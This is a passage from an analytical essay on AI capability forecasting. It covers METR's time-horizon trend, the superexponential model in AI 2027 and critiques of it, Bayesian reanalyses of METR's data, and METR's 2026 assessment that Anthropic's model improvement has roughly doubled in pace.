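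The hyperbolic formula was H = C/(t_s − t)^q, where H is the horizon at time t and t_s is the singularity date. That date depended almost entirely on the exponent q, which the data hardly constrained. It was November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2, 15 November 2026 for q = 3 and December 2027 for q = 5. The first three dates have passed. The date for q = 3 was two days after the singularity date von Foerster calculated for the world's population.

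### The case that each doubling comes faster

*AI 2027* relies heavily on METR's measure. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In the forecast published with the scenario in April 2025, Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and their co-authors gave exponential and superexponential growth roughly equal weight. In the superexponential version, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

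One reason they expected time horizons to grow at an accelerating rate was that horizons had already grown faster since 2024. They also argued that later doublings should be easier because they may require fewer new skills. To go from ten-minute tasks to day-long ones, an AI system has to learn to plan, notice its own mistakes and recover from them, but a system that can already manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year project.

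They also argued that an AI system able to do any task a human expert can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system appears on some date, the horizon has to become infinite by then, and exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show when growth becomes faster than exponential. Horizons could keep growing exponentially until a few months before that date. An infinite horizon also doesn't require feedback, as in the example of the machine with the steadily falling failure rate.

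A more precise version compares AI systems with people at each task length, since people also fail more often on long tasks. Suppose people succeed on half of the tasks that should take 100 hours, and that success falls with length at the same rate (the same β) for people and AI. People then do better at every length until the AI's 50% horizon passes 100 hours, after which the AI does better at every length. A horizon defined as the longest task on which AI matches people would jump to infinity at that point, even though the 50% horizon was still growing smoothly.

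This result depends on the slopes of the two curves. If success falls faster for AI than for people as tasks get longer, there is always some length beyond which people do better. With β at 0.6 for AI and 0.5 for people, the horizon relative to people grows exponentially and never becomes infinite, but it doubles six times as fast as the ordinary horizon. The argument therefore requires good data on how often people fail at very long tasks, where METR has the fewest human results.

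### Criticism of the model, and how it did

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the blogger titotal objected, among other things, that the superexponential curve reaches infinity soon almost wherever it starts. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total, however short the first horizon is. On this curve, a 15-minute horizon grows to a working month in 28 months, and a 15-second horizon does so in 36 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, starting from 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes would add more than two years.

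The forecast therefore depends mainly on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a figure nobody had measured. If each took 5% less time, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, in August 2032 instead of November 2028. At 15%, it would do so in August 2027.

Titotal also objected that the model's curves didn't match METR's earlier data, and that a graph the forecasters had shared didn't show what their model produced. The forecasters accepted some of the criticism and revised the model. In December 2025 they replaced it with a new one, in which coding is fully automated about three years later than in the old one, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

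The next table compares the 10% rule with later results, in hours. All the calculated curves start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of about one hour when it came out in February 2025.

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | 4.5 months, then 10% less each time | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 12 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
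| November 2026 | 8 | 25 | 63 | about 40 (a working week) |

The 7-month trend has clearly failed. The other two trends are much harder to tell apart. In February 2026 they were an hour apart, and both lay within the very wide 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6. The rough figure reported for November lies between them. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

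*AI 2027* matches data from real work much less closely. Naam calculates that its 80% horizons are 111 times longer than those OpenAI reports from its staff's use of AI, and 114 times longer than Google's. A separate estimate from benchmark scores puts the leading models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure. That implies OpenAI's staff could rely on AI 80% of the time only for tasks of about 12 minutes.

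*AI 2027* extrapolated a benchmark, whereas people at OpenAI give their models unclear tasks, some of which may be impossible, so the gap is not simply a forecasting error. The gap does undermine the next step in the scenario, in which long horizons on benchmarks mean that AI can do the research itself.

Mowshowitz reaches the opposite conclusion by looking at research speed instead of task length. He regards the roughly twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic in 2026 as several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project has also moved its forecast dates earlier again. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors expected AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

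### Reanalyses of METR's data

METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates the models' abilities, the difficulty of the tasks and the trend together, using a Bayesian model, which starts from stated assumptions and updates them with the data. If growth is exponential, the estimated doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. As the previous section described, four shapes of trend fit about equally well. They differ most at very long horizons, such as 125 years, roughly the level that the AI Futures Project's newer model associates with automated coding.

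| Trend in the log of the horizon | Reaches 125 years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | none |

The power-law curve could bend upward or downward from exponential growth, and the data favoured an upward bend, so growth slower than exponential looks unlikely among power-law curves. When the model included a curve with a finite-time singularity, the estimated date stayed where the starting assumptions had put it, so the data gave no information about a singularity.

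The 80% horizons depend heavily on whether they are defined for a task of typical difficulty or for one picked at random, because tasks that take people the same time can differ a lot in difficulty for AI. For a task of typical difficulty, the Bayesian model gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 21 minutes. For a task picked at random, it gives less than one minute, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate more than the easiest raise it. METR's figure was 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own Bayesian model, which treated estimated human times separately from measured ones, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He also noted that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times.

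Switching from typical to random tasks delays a one-month 80% horizon by 20 months on the straight line and 11 months on the quadratic. The delay is shorter on the quadratic because a steeper curve makes up for a lower starting point sooner, which is the same objection titotal raised.

In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry tested how much the analysis affects estimates for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6, then the best model, had a horizon of 12 hours in the standard analysis.

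| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | falls to 9 hours |
| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use other reasonable success curves | falls by up to 35% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | falls by about 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

In the first row, the horizon gets shorter even though counting those tasks as successes can only improve the model's record. This happens because the logistic curve gives failure on a very easy task almost no probability, so a few such failures make the curve slope more gently and extend to longer tasks. The result in the second row comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any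 of the public tasks.

About one in five expert estimates of how long a task takes humans is wrong by more than a factor of four, according to Barry. The longest tasks on a list are disproportionately ones whose length someone has overestimated. The newest models' horizons depend most on these tasks, so they are more likely to be too long than too short, which probably makes the recent trend look too steep.

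The effect on the trend is small, however. Reducing the latest horizon by 35% removes 0.6 of a doubling, or about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. The horizon doubles about six times in two years, so this is a tenth of those doublings. In ErnestScribbler's check, described earlier, the horizons could also shift a lot while the doubling time barely changed.

METR's method assumes that each time the human time for a task doubles, the task gets harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead used the results of 26 AI models to estimate a flexible curve for how difficulty rises with human time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose in nearly a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase.

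A flat stretch like this can look like acceleration. Suppose an AI's ability improves at a constant rate, and a tenfold increase in task length normally takes a year but takes only three months between 3 and 30 minutes. The doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to 0.9 months, then return to 3.6 months. Someone who had data only up to 30 minutes might wrongly conclude that progress was super-exponential.

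Nguyen and Fithian's curve beat the standard method on all twelve of their scores for predicting results on tasks left out of the fit. Most of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the flat stretch can't explain the fast growth measured in 2026. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted the models' estimated ability instead of the horizons, the result followed METR's chart almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996.

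They are less sure about longer tasks. No task in the set they studied takes more than 30 hours, and beyond that length difficulty could level off or rise steeply. If it levels off, horizons will rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. That would fit the idea in *AI 2027* that a two-year project needs few skills that a one-year project doesn't, but the sharp rise would then be due to the tasks and wouldn't show that AI was improving faster.

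### No fixed scale for capability

Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability*. Deciding whether AI is improving faster requires an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. A higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better. For example, going from never making scientific breakthroughs to sometimes making them would be transformative, while further increases in the success rate would matter much less. On another test, the last few points might matter most.

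If this is right, progress across the same models could be accelerating on one reasonable scale and slowing on another, and no amount of data would settle which scale to use. The charts of qubit counts and their exponentials showed this for quantum computing.

Although time horizons are measured in real units, Lewis's objection still applies to anyone who treats each doubling as a fixed amount of progress. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that doublings are not equal in this way. The objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that horizons now double faster, because that claim is about task lengths and doesn't depend on a scale for capability.

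The objection is also weaker when several different measures speed up at about the same time. ECI, the time horizon and Epoch AI's mathematics index all sped up when reasoning models arrived, and it would be a coincidence if all three scales had stretched at that moment. But the three measures overlap, and WeirdML showed no such change.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evidence from inside a company could show whether AI is speeding up its own development, which no public benchmark shows directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use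 of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
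| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

A multiple of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The second row matters at least as much as the first, because the 95% range covers random error within one analysis. Another reasonable analysis could give 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration.

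METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or benchmarks may understate its models' ability because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more.

The result also depends on the scale, because a ratio of two speeds on AECI is meaningful only if a point near the top represents as much progress as a point lower down, which Lewis doubts. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent AECI trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before that. If 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, as they did on ECI when Epoch AI launched it, 29 points a year would mean a doubling about every two months. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months. The two figures cover different sets of models, but the gap is a reason not to convert one measure into the other.

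Even if the scores did speed up, a single jump might account for it. Claude Mythos, a larger family of models that Anthropic introduced in 2026, scored well above its predecessors. Mowshowitz says that the scores of public models alone could be explained by one jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Scores from unreleased models, which METR could include, rule out that explanation and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. When dprkay replotted the data, a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit quite well. On that reading, Anthropic's progress has still accelerated, but by less than METR's headline figure.

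The change of slope also has a rival explanation. In November 2026 nostalgebraist (2024), in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, compared companies separately. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning training arrived. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, but then did so by about the same factor. The leading edge of the field did not speed up twice, because first one company and then the other set the pace. Nostalgebraist suggests that METR may have measured the same one-time gain from reasoning training, reaching Anthropic a year later.

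This explanation fits the figure of 1.4 for all developers, since their earlier trend already includes OpenAI's speed-up. But Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that could reason at length, in February 2025, eight months before the period in which METR found the faster pace. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic scaled up reasoning training long after introducing it.

METR thinks AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it calls this a very uncertain guess. If the extra pace is 0.9 times the old rate, 80% of it is about 0.7, so without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation could still apply to the start of the period. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident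 that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Outsiders can't check the 80% because of the redactions. The agreement let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't public, and let METR say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said the withheld details could help competitors speed up their own work, which is plausible. But the published case rests mainly on AECI, the part most open to the objections above, and readers have to trust METR's claim that the hidden part is stronger. METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

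There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the assessment and wrote that the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" appears to have been crossed.

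The competing explanations predict different gains in AECI for 2027. If reasoning training caused the change, AECI should keep rising by about 29 points a year until the method stops working. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate itself should rise. If it rose by another factor of 1.9 over the year, AECI would gain about 42 points. The 13-point difference is more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on ECI, so a year of scores could reveal it, provided the benchmarks behind AECI don't reach their limits first.
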